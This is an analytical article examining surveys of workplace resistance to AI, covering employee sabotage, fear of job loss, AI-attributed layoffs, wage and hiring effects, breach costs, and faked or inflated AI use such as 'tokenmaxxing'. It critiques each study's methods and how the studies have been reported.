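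Another possibility is that young people use more unapproved tools. The Pew and Seramount figures show that they don't generally use AI more at work than people in their thirties and forties, so greater use alone is an unlikely explanation. But the young people who do use it may rely on it more. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 2,500 knowledge workers and IT managers by Workplace Intelligence and the software company GoTo, in which 62% of Gen Z workers said they relied on AI too much, compared with half of all workers. Someone who depends on a chatbot has a strong reason to open a personal account when their company blocks it.

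A breakdown of each act by age would show whether young workers resist AI more. If the gap between younger and older employees disappears once Writer leaves out using unapproved tools and entering data into public ones, the 44% figure for young employees mostly reflects enthusiastic users breaking rules. If young employees are also more likely to spoil work on purpose or tamper with performance metrics, their behavior is closer to rebellion.

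Careless answers could also account for part of the gap. Across Workplace Intelligence's surveys, young respondents were more likely than average to say that they sabotage AI, that they rely on it too much and that it makes their jobs harder. This is slightly suspicious, because people who agree with everything would give the same answers. But Dunham reports that Gen Z and older frontline workers were equally likely to say that their company had never asked how AI was affecting them, so the young didn't agree more with every statement.

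Writer or its research agency could check the age gap by removing respondents who finished too fast, contradicted themselves or gave an age that didn't match the panel supplier's records. If the gap barely changed, it would be much more convincing.

Young people may also be more willing to admit misconduct. The surveys don't test this, but Seramount's result hints at the opposite, at least for AI use, because its young respondents were the least comfortable acknowledging it. However, telling a colleague is different from answering an anonymous questionnaire. Writer's raw data can't show whether young people are more willing to admit misconduct because it records only what people were willing to say. For unapproved tools, a company could compare employees' answers with its usage logs to see whether young workers break the rules more often or are just more likely to admit it.

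## Whether fear of losing work drives the resistance

Of the 348 employees Writer counted as saboteurs in 2026, 30% said they didn't want AI to take over their job. This was the most common reason and has dominated the coverage, but about 70% of the saboteurs didn't choose it. The roughly 104 who did were 9% of all employees surveyed.

### The reasons saboteurs gave

Writer's 2025 report lists eight reasons for sabotage and the share of saboteurs who chose each. ITPro, Wilkins and other journalists have reported a total of five reasons for 2026.

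| Reason | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanting AI to take over their job | 28% | 30% |
| AI has too many security issues | 28% | 28% |
| AI diminishes their value or creativity | 33% | 26% |
| The company's AI strategy is poorly executed | 22% | 26% |
| AI adds to their workload | 24% | 20% |
| The company's AI tools are low-quality | 28% | Not reported |
| AI is inherently biased and unethical | 20% | Not reported |
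| Not liking change | 17% | Not reported |

People could choose several reasons. The 2025 figures add up to 200%, so the average saboteur chose two. Fortune calls job loss the "primary motivation" of the 30% who chose it, but some of them may have cared more about another of their reasons.

In 2025, the most common reason employees gave for sabotage was that AI diminished people's value or creativity. In 2026, that answer fell by seven percentage points and fear of losing work rose by two, which put fear of losing work first. The two surveys included 248 and 348 saboteurs, so the margin of error on each change is about seven points, and the new order could easily be due to chance.

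Feeling devalued is similar to fearing for your job, but a copywriter who expects to stay employed may still resent spending the day correcting a chatbot's drafts. Between 30% and 56% of employees who admitted sabotage in the 2026 survey chose at least one of these two reasons, depending on how many chose both, so at least 44% chose neither.

The security answer is puzzling because the most common act in the first survey was entering company information into an unapproved tool. Someone worried about leaks might refuse to use a chatbot, but would be unlikely to paste a contract into a public one. Wilkins writes that these employees distrusted their company's in-house AI, which would make more sense, but the 2025 answer was about AI in general. If Writer published the reasons for each act separately, readers could see whether fear of losing their jobs was more common among people who spoiled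 work on purpose than among those who used an unapproved chatbot.

The reasons for sabotage come from saboteurs of all ages, so they don't show that fear drives Gen Z in particular. The 104 people who cited job fear could include none of the Gen Z saboteurs or, if there were only 106 of them, nearly all.

Writer also gives no figure for how many of the other employees feared for their jobs. Fortune (2026) cites a KPMG finding that four in ten workers fear losing theirs. If that is true of office workers generally, the saboteurs may not be unusually frightened. Fear doesn't necessarily lead to resistance. Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker interviewed for a story in Fortune (2026), thinks AI could soon replace him and is "planning ahead", but he regularly uses it to find health services for elderly patients.

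### What other workers say

Software Finder, which helps businesses choose software, asked more directly about fear in its June 2026 survey of American workers. Forty-five percent said fear of becoming replaceable had made them less willing to use AI at work. That is a share of all workers surveyed, including keen AI users, though Fortune's account makes it sound like the share of resisters who hold back for that reason.

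Fortune's phrase "actively resisting" is too strong for the 50% of workers whom Software Finder counts as resisting new AI tools, because the 50% includes people who described themselves as "wait-and-see". Only 15% said they avoided new AI tools unless they had to use them.

Far fewer people named fear of being replaced as their main obstacle. Among hesitant workers, 24% said they didn't trust the tool's output, 19% preferred the way they already worked, and 18% were concerned about AI replacing their role. Many people seem to worry about being replaced but not to avoid AI for that reason.

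Software Finder could test whether fear predicts resistance by comparing workers who fear replacement with those who don't, but it hasn't published that comparison. Its figures for different groups are mixed. Individual contributors were more likely than managers to name replacement as their main concern (20% against 12%) and to resist (57% against 36%), as you would expect if fear drives resistance.

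The differences between generations give less support to the idea that fear drives resistance. Fifty-six percent of Gen Z said fear had influenced them, compared with 42% of Gen X, but Gen Z was only slightly more likely to resist, at 52% compared with 45%. Millennials resisted at the same rate as Gen Z. The survey had about 150 Gen Z respondents, so the difference in resistance between Gen Z and Gen X could be due to chance.

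Fear of losing work has the most trouble explaining the results for technology workers. Their rate of resistance, 37%, was the lowest among the large industries, even though technology companies have announced more job cuts in 2026 than companies in any other industry. The highest rate was 58%, among workers in wholesale and retail. A better explanation may be that AI is more useful in technology jobs, where 68% of workers said it had meaningfully improved their work, compared with 49% in wholesale and retail.

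Fear of job loss also ranked below other concerns in two other surveys. Omni Calculator, a calculator website, surveyed 918 employed Americans in 2026 and found that 26% had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. The most common reason for limiting AI use was pride in one's own work (39%), followed by distrust of AI's accuracy (33%). *US workers fear AI dependence more than job losses* (Tarre, 2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 full-time workers, who more often feared becoming dependent on AI than losing their jobs to it.

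Pride is a more flattering reason to give than fear, so these surveys may understate fear. But most saboteurs in Writer's survey didn't choose job loss as a reason, even though it was one of the options, which also suggests that fear is one motive among several.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

EMARKETER argues that the saboteurs' fear is justified because 69% of executives in Writer's survey reported layoffs due to AI. Writer is inconsistent about whether these layoffs were under way or only planned. Either way, the figure doesn't show how many people lost their jobs, since an executive at a company of 10,000 could have said yes after it dismissed three translators.

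Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first 11 months of 2025, just before Workplace Intelligence began its second survey, employers blamed AI for 54,694 cuts. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), that was less than 5% of the total.

AI's share of job cuts has since risen sharply. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's December release, gives the latest figures. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, 21% of the total. In November they blamed it for 20,992 cuts, 28% of that month's total and more than 16 times the October figure.

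AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts through November at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. If the total hadn't fallen, AI's share would have been about 12%. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI also amount to only about one for every 1,200 workers in a US workforce of about 170 million.

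These are also announcements, and employers choose which reasons to give. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Some plans take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

Still, more office workers now have reason to take notice. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the firm's Andy Challenger says that consumer products makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", are now citing AI as a reason for job cuts. Insurers, which employ many people in the departments Writer surveyed, announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November, their highest monthly total on record.

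Very few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, while 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to it.

Even 3% may be too high. That would be about 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023, by Challenger's count. That count misses jobs that companies cut without an announcement, but careless survey answers could also account for much of the 3%. In Pew's test, such answers produced even larger shares of false claims.

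Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (summarised in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). He compared people whose jobs contain many tasks that Anthropic's model Claude automates with people in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment hadn't worsened for the first group relative to the second. He thinks this is because AI is good at some tasks and poor at others, and no occupation consists only of tasks Claude can handle.

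Anthropic has an interest in reassuring people about AI, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned of large job losses. The latest official figures don't show a surge in unemployment either. According to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%.

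### Smaller paychecks

AI could hold down workers' pay even if they keep their jobs. Fortune uses this idea to explain the sabotage, writing that workers "seem to know that these machines will make them poorer". But none of the eight reasons in Writer's 2025 report is about pay, and employees would struggle to notice if their wages were growing more slowly than those in other occupations.

The evidence for lower pay comes from Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They followed pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. To measure exposure to AI, they used an index from Anthropic that estimates what share of an occupation's tasks people do with Claude. They then estimated this equation:

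log(real wage) = occupation effect + year effect + β × exposure × (1 from 2023 on, 0 before)

The occupation effect accounts for programmers always earning more than clerks, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect everyone, such as a recession. β then measures how pay in exposed occupations changed after ChatGPT arrived, relative to pay elsewhere. Edlich and Slok found that real pay grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in highly exposed occupations, with no significant effect on employment. That figure compares average pay in 2023–25 with average pay in 2015–22, so it isn't a yearly rate.

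The figure is much less reliable than it looks because it depends on the cutoff for high exposure. Edlich and Slok define an occupation as highly exposed if people use Claude for at least half of its tasks, and only 11 of the 321 qualify. The effect shrank to 1.9 points when they lowered the cutoff to 40% of tasks, and to 1.7 points, which was no longer statistically significant, when they raised it to 60%. They write that their main result "sits between these estimates", but it is more than three times as large as either.

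The explanation is probably that they used the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of sorting occupations into exposed and not exposed. They report an estimate for blue-collar occupations, which they couldn't have made by sorting because none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. If they used the score, 6.7 points would be the difference between an occupation where nobody uses Claude and one where people use it for everything. The 11 exposed occupations average about 0.63 and the others about 0.16, so the gap between the two groups would be about 3 points.

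The paper's appendix also points to a smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by an average of 0.9% in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321 occupations. Pay rose in four of the 11, including customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the group's workers. If the full effect is larger, most of it must come from 2025 or from changes before ChatGPT was widely used.

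The appendix includes an occupation from each of the six departments in Writer's survey:

| Occupation | Exposure score | Change in jobs, 2022–24 | Change in real pay, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 0.65 | +7.8% | +2.1% |
| Sales representatives (wholesale and manufacturing, non-technical) | 0.63 | −0.5% | −1.3% |
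| Financial and investment analysts | 0.57 | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Human resources specialists | 0.40 | +9.8% | +1.6% |
| Lawyers | 0.17 | +5.7% | +4.0% |

These figures are American, end a year before Writer's survey, and can't show what would have happened without AI. But they don't show a collapse in these workers' pay. Customer service workers have the clearest reason to worry, because their field lost jobs and people use AI for most of its tasks.

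Edlich and Slok also go too far when they suggest that companies are cutting pay rather than jobs. They estimate a 6.4% fall in employment, almost the same as for pay, but the margin of error is about 17 points, so they can't rule out a large loss of jobs or a modest gain.

Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) raises another objection. Companies building data centres need electricians and construction workers, which may have raised pay in occupations that hardly use AI. Workers exposed to AI would then have fallen behind even if AI had not reduced their pay. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their results and that they could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations.

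The results also depend on which index of AI exposure is used. In a separate article, Apollo notes that five such indexes disagree most about the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers and writers. Fortune also cites a literature review that found little evidence in most datasets of economy-wide job losses or lower wages. McCrory's conclusion about unemployment and Apollo's about pay can both be true, because people can earn less without losing their jobs.

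### Fewer openings for beginners

The best evidence that AI is already affecting jobs concerns young people trying to start a career. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. After adjusting for company-wide changes, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Experienced workers' employment was stable. Pay had changed much less than employment, the opposite of what Edlich and Slok concluded.

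*年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the August 2026 update, reports that the gap has since widened on a simpler measure, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The latter figure means that employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers elsewhere. Most of the change came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

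The Stanford economists list several reasons for caution about their result. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it had opened before generative AI was widespread. It is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys, and it depends more on the choice of statistical model once they adjust for each company's overall hiring.

France, one of the countries in Writer's survey, shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies. Young people with permanent jobs were therefore in a much better position than those looking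 for work.

Recent graduates have had a hard time finding work in the US, but it isn't clear that AI is to blame. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026 and says AI may be partly responsible. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment, relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, when a new class entered the job market that summer. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't classed as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change that conclusion.

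Everyone in Writer's employee sample had a job, so the sample excluded the people most affected by weaker hiring. Young employees in the sample may still have had good reason to worry about finding their next job, even if their current one was fairly safe. But that worry could make them more careful. Phil Camporeale, an investment strategist at JPMorgan, told Axios that workers in exposed fields are "more desperate in a way to keep their jobs" and no longer ask for the raises they once did.

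Workers who fear losing their jobs might be reluctant to risk dismissal by sabotaging the company's AI plans, and might pretend to support them instead. In Software Finder's survey, 18% of Gen Z workers admitted to pretending to use AI while doing the task by hand, compared with 12% of Gen X.

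## What resistance costs companies and how they respond

Seventy-six percent of the executives in Writer's survey call employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future, and 67% believe an unapproved AI tool has already caused a leak or breach. Both figures reflect executives' opinions, without a count of leaks or an estimate of losses.

The executives were also judging a very broad category. According to Writer's full 2026 report, as quoted in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Refusing AI at work could put your job at risk*, only "a few" employees admit to tampering with performance metrics or deliberately producing poor work. Most of the 348 saboteurs therefore probably did neither, and an executive who had deliberately poor work in mind when answering was probably worrying about one of the rarer forms of sabotage.

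### Breaches, abandoned tools and spoiled work

The best measurements of what unapproved AI use costs come from a yearly study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors. In IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which covered 600 organisations, heavy use of unapproved AI added $670,000, or roughly 15%, to the average breach cost of about $4.5 million.

IBM (2026) put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, unapproved AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier, and the average cost of those breaches also rose. More than two thirds of the organisations had no process for limiting unapproved AI.

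This is much better evidence than executives' beliefs because it concerns real breaches. But every organisation in the study had suffered one, so the results can't show whether unapproved AI makes a breach more likely. Unapproved AI could also be involved in a breach without causing it. If half a company's staff use personal chatbots, for example, it could turn up in an incident that began with a stolen password. Companies that lose track of their AI tools may neglect other security too, which would make their breaches expensive for other reasons. IBM also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells security software.

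What a typical company should expect to lose depends on two things:

expected yearly cost = chance of a breach that year × average cost of a breach

IBM's figures cover the average cost of a breach but not whether unapproved tools make one more likely. That second effect could matter far more. If the chance of a breach is 5% a year, the extra $670,000 per breach works out at $33,500 a year. If unapproved tools also doubled that chance to 10%, they would add more than $200,000 a year on top of that.

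Writer's 67% looks high beside IBM's 43%, since IBM studied only organisations that had definitely had a breach. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Writer's has no time limit and some executives may count any company data pasted into a public chatbot as a leak. Still, the gap is a reason not to read the 67% as the share of companies that have had a breach in IBM's sense.

When employees simply refuse to use AI, the company loses whatever it would have gained from it. In Software Finder's June survey, 33% of workers said their company had introduced an AI tool that employees later largely stopped using. Most of the money spent on those tools was probably wasted. But 32% said AI tools had improved their productivity or the quality of their work very little or not at all, so some of the people who gave up on a tool may have been right to. Gartner has warned that sabotage will waste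 AI spending, but this is a forecast.

The cost of deliberate sabotage is the hardest to estimate. Few well-sourced cases record both what employees did to an AI project and what it cost. The closest is IgniteTech, a business software company that replaced most of its staff, but that account comes mainly from its chief executive.

### Threats and dismissals

Sixty percent of executives in Writer's survey plan to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI. Seventy-seven percent said that people who refuse to become proficient won't get promotions or leadership roles. Benefits and Pensions Monitor reports that 79% of the executives say they have already made it clear that failing to adopt AI will limit a person's career.

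Only 27% of employees believe they could lose their job for refusing to use AI, according to Allwork.Space's *69% of Companies Are Cutting Jobs for AI* (2026), which concludes that most workers don't grasp the risk.

That may be true, but the employees could also be right. The 77% were warning about promotions, raises and leadership roles, so an employee could believe the warning and still expect to keep their job. The 60% figure is about what executives plan to do, and Writer's press release doesn't report how many have dismissed anyone for refusing. The two groups may also have worked at different companies. All the employees already used AI, so most had probably never refused to use it and were guessing what would happen if they did.

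IgniteTech did carry out the threat. In early 2023 its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, decided that generative AI would determine whether the company survived. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* that Vaughan introduced "AI Monday", when employees in every department could work only on AI projects, not customer calls or budgets. The company paid for AI tools and classes and brought in outside experts. By the first quarter of 2024 it had replaced nearly 80% of its staff, according to headcount figures that *Fortune* reviewed. Vaughan said this was hundreds of people but wouldn't give an exact number.

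Lichtenberg writes that the training failed because of "mass resistance, even sabotage". But the resistance Vaughan describes was open. Some people said they weren't going to do it, and technical staff kept talking about what AI couldn't do. The article gives no example of anyone secretly sabotaging work. Technical staff resisted most, while sales and marketing staff were enthusiastic. Writer surveyed no technical staff, so if other companies resemble IgniteTech, the survey missed the most resistant group.

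Accounts of the training also differ. *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026) refers to a year of training but quotes Vaughan as saying it took one day a week for a quarter. The shorter period fits the dates better, since most of the replacements happened within a year of the decision. It would also mean the programme used about 5% of a year's payroll, not the 20% that some descriptions suggest.

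Vaughan reports that by the end of 2024 IgniteTech had launched two patent-pending AI products, bought the software company Khoros, and reached a profit margin of nearly 75% before interest, tax and some accounting charges. He says the company could build a product ready for customers in as little as four days, and that by early 2026 it was hiring again in every department.

These results don't show that the dismissals worked. Lichtenberg gives no profit margin from before the change, and a company that replaces most of its staff may save money whatever the new staff think of AI. The results also come from one company with no comparison, so it's unclear whether IgniteTech would have done as well, or better, if it had kept its experienced staff and given them more time.

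Vaughan doesn't advise other companies to replace 80% of their staff; Lichtenberg quotes him as saying, "I do not recommend that at all." But at a conference in June 2026, Vaughan said that if he did it over again, he "would have started with that first", before any training. The statements are compatible if he regards IgniteTech as a special case, but executives could cite them to support opposite decisions.

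Joshua Wöhle, whose company Mindstone trains employees to use AI, told Lichtenberg it can be "kinder" to force people through the change because it is happening so fast. But he also said you can't really blame them for resisting, since the technology industry wrongly promised that blockchain and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) would change everything.

### Promotions for heavy users

Executives also offer rewards. Ninety-two percent told Writer they are cultivating a class of "AI elite" employees, and Writer reports that "super-users" were about three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a raise in the past year. Writer's summary article is inconsistent about this result, describing it once as a raise and a promotion and once as a raise or a promotion, which is much easier to achieve.

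Lomanto (2026), Writer's chief marketing officer, says in *Key findings from our 2026 AI adoption survey* that super-users make up around 40% of employees in marketing, sales, human resources and customer support. The slow adopters, or "laggards", are people who aren't comfortable with AI and rarely go beyond basic prompts. Comparing these two extremes leaves out everyone in between and makes the gap look larger than it would between, say, above-average and below-average users.

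"Three times as likely" also leaves out the actual percentages, which could be 30% and 10%, or 3% and 1%. If 15% of 480 super-users and 5% of 120 laggards had received both rewards, the laggards' figure would be based on six people, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.7.

Even a precise ratio wouldn't show that using AI got anyone promoted, because the promotion may have come first. For example, a marketing assistant who became a team leader last summer might use a chatbot more because they now have reports to write and staff to assess. They would appear in a January survey as a super-user with a recent promotion.

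Rank could produce a similar pattern, because half the employees in the sample were managers. Suppose AI had no effect on anyone's career, but 25% of managers and 5% of other employees received both rewards. If managers made up 70% of super-users and 30% of laggards, then 19% of super-users and 11% of laggards would have received both, a 1.7-fold difference. Rank alone probably can't explain a threefold difference, but differences in ambition, ability and company growth could add to its effect.

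Software Finder's pay figures have the same problem. Workers who resisted AI earned $65,645 on average, about 20% less than the $81,526 earned by those who embraced it. But individual contributors were more likely than managers to resist, and they usually earn less whatever they think of AI.

AI use may lead to promotion, because so many executives say they reward it. If so, ambitious employees would be sensible to use it, but their promotions wouldn't show that it had made them better at their jobs. To test whether AI use leads to promotion, Writer would need to record people's AI use at the start of a year and then compare promotions among employees with the same rank, department and past performance. An experiment that gave training or better tools to randomly chosen employees would provide stronger evidence.

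### Usage targets and faked use

If employers reward people for using AI, some will pretend to use it. In Software Finder's June survey, 13% of workers admitted making it look as if they were using AI while doing the task by hand, and 39% had felt pressure to appear engaged with a tool they rarely used. This pressure was more common at organisations with at least 250 workers (43%) than at the smallest employers (21%).

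Other surveys have found similar or larger shares, depending on what they asked. In a survey by the recruitment company Howdy.com, 16% of professionals said they had pretended to use AI (eWeek, 2025). *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) describes a survey by the workforce analytics company Visier in which nearly half of workers exaggerated how much they used AI or how skilled they were with it. WalkMe asked about pretending to know AI in a meeting (Fortune, 2026).

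| Survey | Respondents | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Finder, June 2026 | 1,005 US workers | Appearing to use AI while working by hand | 13% |
| Howdy.com, 2025 | 1,047 full-time professionals | Pretending to use AI | 16% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | 2,037 US workers | Pretending to know AI in a meeting | 28% |
| Visier, 2026 | 1,000 US workers | Exaggerating their AI use or expertise | 48% |

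WalkMe's figure fell from 45% in 2025. Pretending may be getting rarer as people learn to use the tools, but some of the fall could come from a change in who answered. Everyone in the 2025 survey used AI at work, while Fortune describes the 2026 respondents only as working adults.

McEachran reports that Andrea Derler, who works on research at Visier, has said exaggeration is more likely where employers require AI use or seem to judge people by it. This makes sense, but the companies that require AI use may be the ones whose staff were already avoiding it. A fairer test would follow the same employees before and after their company introduced a requirement.

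A second Software Finder survey, on faking productivity in general, found a similar pattern. Sixty-three percent of workers at companies with monitoring software said it made them more likely to fake activity, and 3% said it made them less likely. Thirteen percent of workers at monitored companies used devices that move the mouse automatically, compared with 7% at unmonitored companies. But 43% of workers at unmonitored companies also faked being busy, so monitoring can't be the only cause.

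The clearest examples of inflated AI use come from technology companies that count tokens, the pieces of text, each about four characters long, that AI models process. Employees call inflating the count "tokenmaxxing". *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises *Financial Times* reporting that some Amazon staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal ranking. Amazon had told them that the count wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching it anyway.

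A Meta employee built a ranking called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's model Claude, which gave titles such as "Token Legend" to the heaviest AI users among more than 85,000 staff. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that some employees left AI agents running for hours to increase their token totals. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens over 30 days, which Munis estimates could have cost more than $1.4 million. The ranking's creator took it down two days after *The Information* revealed it.

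Meta's employees together used more than 60 trillion tokens in that period. At $5 per million, the price Munis used, that would have cost about $300 million. Meta may well pay less than list price, and much of the use was surely real work, so the $300 million isn't an estimate of waste. But even if only 1% of the tokens were used to climb the ranking, those would have cost about $3 million for the month at list price.

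Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce also used tokens deliberately to hit usage targets. None of these reports shows how common the practice was, and most of the people involved seem to have been engineers, whom Writer didn't survey. But the reports describe specific behaviour at named companies, which coverage of AI sabotage usually doesn't.

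When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Token counts can help a company see whether people use its tools, but only while nobody has a reason to inflate them. Maurer (2026), in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Offers HR a Valuable Lesson About Metrics*, advises HR departments to expect this problem whenever they measure activity instead of results.

One of the hostile acts in Writer's survey is tampering with metrics to make AI look less effective. Inflating the count of AI use also gives executives false figures, but in the opposite direction. It hides resistance, and a company could easily mistake it for success.

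Some companies have changed course. Amazon restricted its usage figures so that only employees and their direct managers could see them, according to People Managing People's *Don't Lose the Plot*. This ends the public competition, but the direct manager, who most likely writes the employee's performance review, can still see the figures. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* reports that the practice has generally declined as a company policy.

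### Whether gentler measures work

Most advice to employers favours training, better tools, clearer rules and more consultation. The evidence that these raise AI use is weak, because it comes mainly from surveys and individual companies. A company could test a training course by offering it to half its teams, chosen at random, and comparing how much the two halves use AI three months later.

The comparison matters because AI use is rising anyway. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Half used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 46% the quarter before. A company that ran a course that winter and saw a similar rise might wrongly credit the course.

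China Widener of the consulting firm Deloitte told Stoller that executives devote 93% of their AI budgets to technology and 7% to helping the workforce adopt it. Companies therefore have room to spend more on adoption, though this split doesn't show whether doing so would work. IgniteTech's programme was unusually generous and, by Vaughan's account, still failed to persuade many people, but a few months may be too short to win over sceptics, especially if their criticisms of the tools were fair.

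If employees use unapproved tools because the company's own tools are poor, better approved tools should reduce that use. Kevin Chung, Writer's chief strategy officer, told Lichtenberg that the sabotage in the first survey came from frustration with tools that didn't work, not from fear of the technology, and that people decided to "run my own thing".

But supplying a tool doesn't stop employees from using their own. In a Gartner survey, 88% of employees with access to their company's AI also used personal AI tools for work, mainly to save time, as Dynamic Business reports. Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, but it didn't compare good company tools with bad ones, so the result doesn't show that better tools would fail. Gartner (2026) warns that most leaders mistake access to AI for results.

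In Software Finder's June survey, 21% of the workers who resisted AI said clearer evidence of benefits would make them more likely to adopt a new tool, 20% wanted to trust its output more, and 17% wanted it to fit better into their work. Fourteen percent said nothing would change their mind. These answers suggest that a demonstration on an employee's own tasks would persuade employees more effectively than a general talk about the future, though people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Only 16% of all workers surveyed thought their company was adopting AI purely for its business value, and the rest saw hype, competition or a mix of motives.

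Clear rules are the cheapest measure, and the need for them is obvious, since a third of workers in WalkMe's survey didn't know which tools their employer approved. Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst at the Futurum Group, argues in Fortune that unapproved use "isn't a behavior to penalize" but a sign of gaps that employers should fix. A list of approved tools would help people who break the rules by accident, but it wouldn't stop those who know the rules and prefer ChatGPT. No study cited here measures how large each group is.

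Giving employees a say might help companies find out what is wrong with a tool before people abandon it. Only 6% of workers in Software Finder's survey thought managers had a very accurate idea of how often employees used new AI tools, and 24% of workers, including 32% of remote workers, would feel uncomfortable telling their manager they would rather not use one.

A BCG survey found that employees had a better experience when companies used AI to redesign whole processes instead of just handing out tools. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better both at redesigning processes and at giving employees a good experience. BCG also sells advice on such projects. Gartner found that employees use AI more when they understand their future role, but the causation may run the other way, since people who already use AI a lot may find it easier to picture that role.

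Union agreements give employees a firmer say than consultation does. But a contract like the PEN Guild's, which requires notice, is meant to protect members rather than increase AI use, so the number of members who use a chatbot is a poor measure of its success. A survey could ask respondents whether a union or works council had negotiated their employer's AI rules, to check whether employees with such a contract also resist less.
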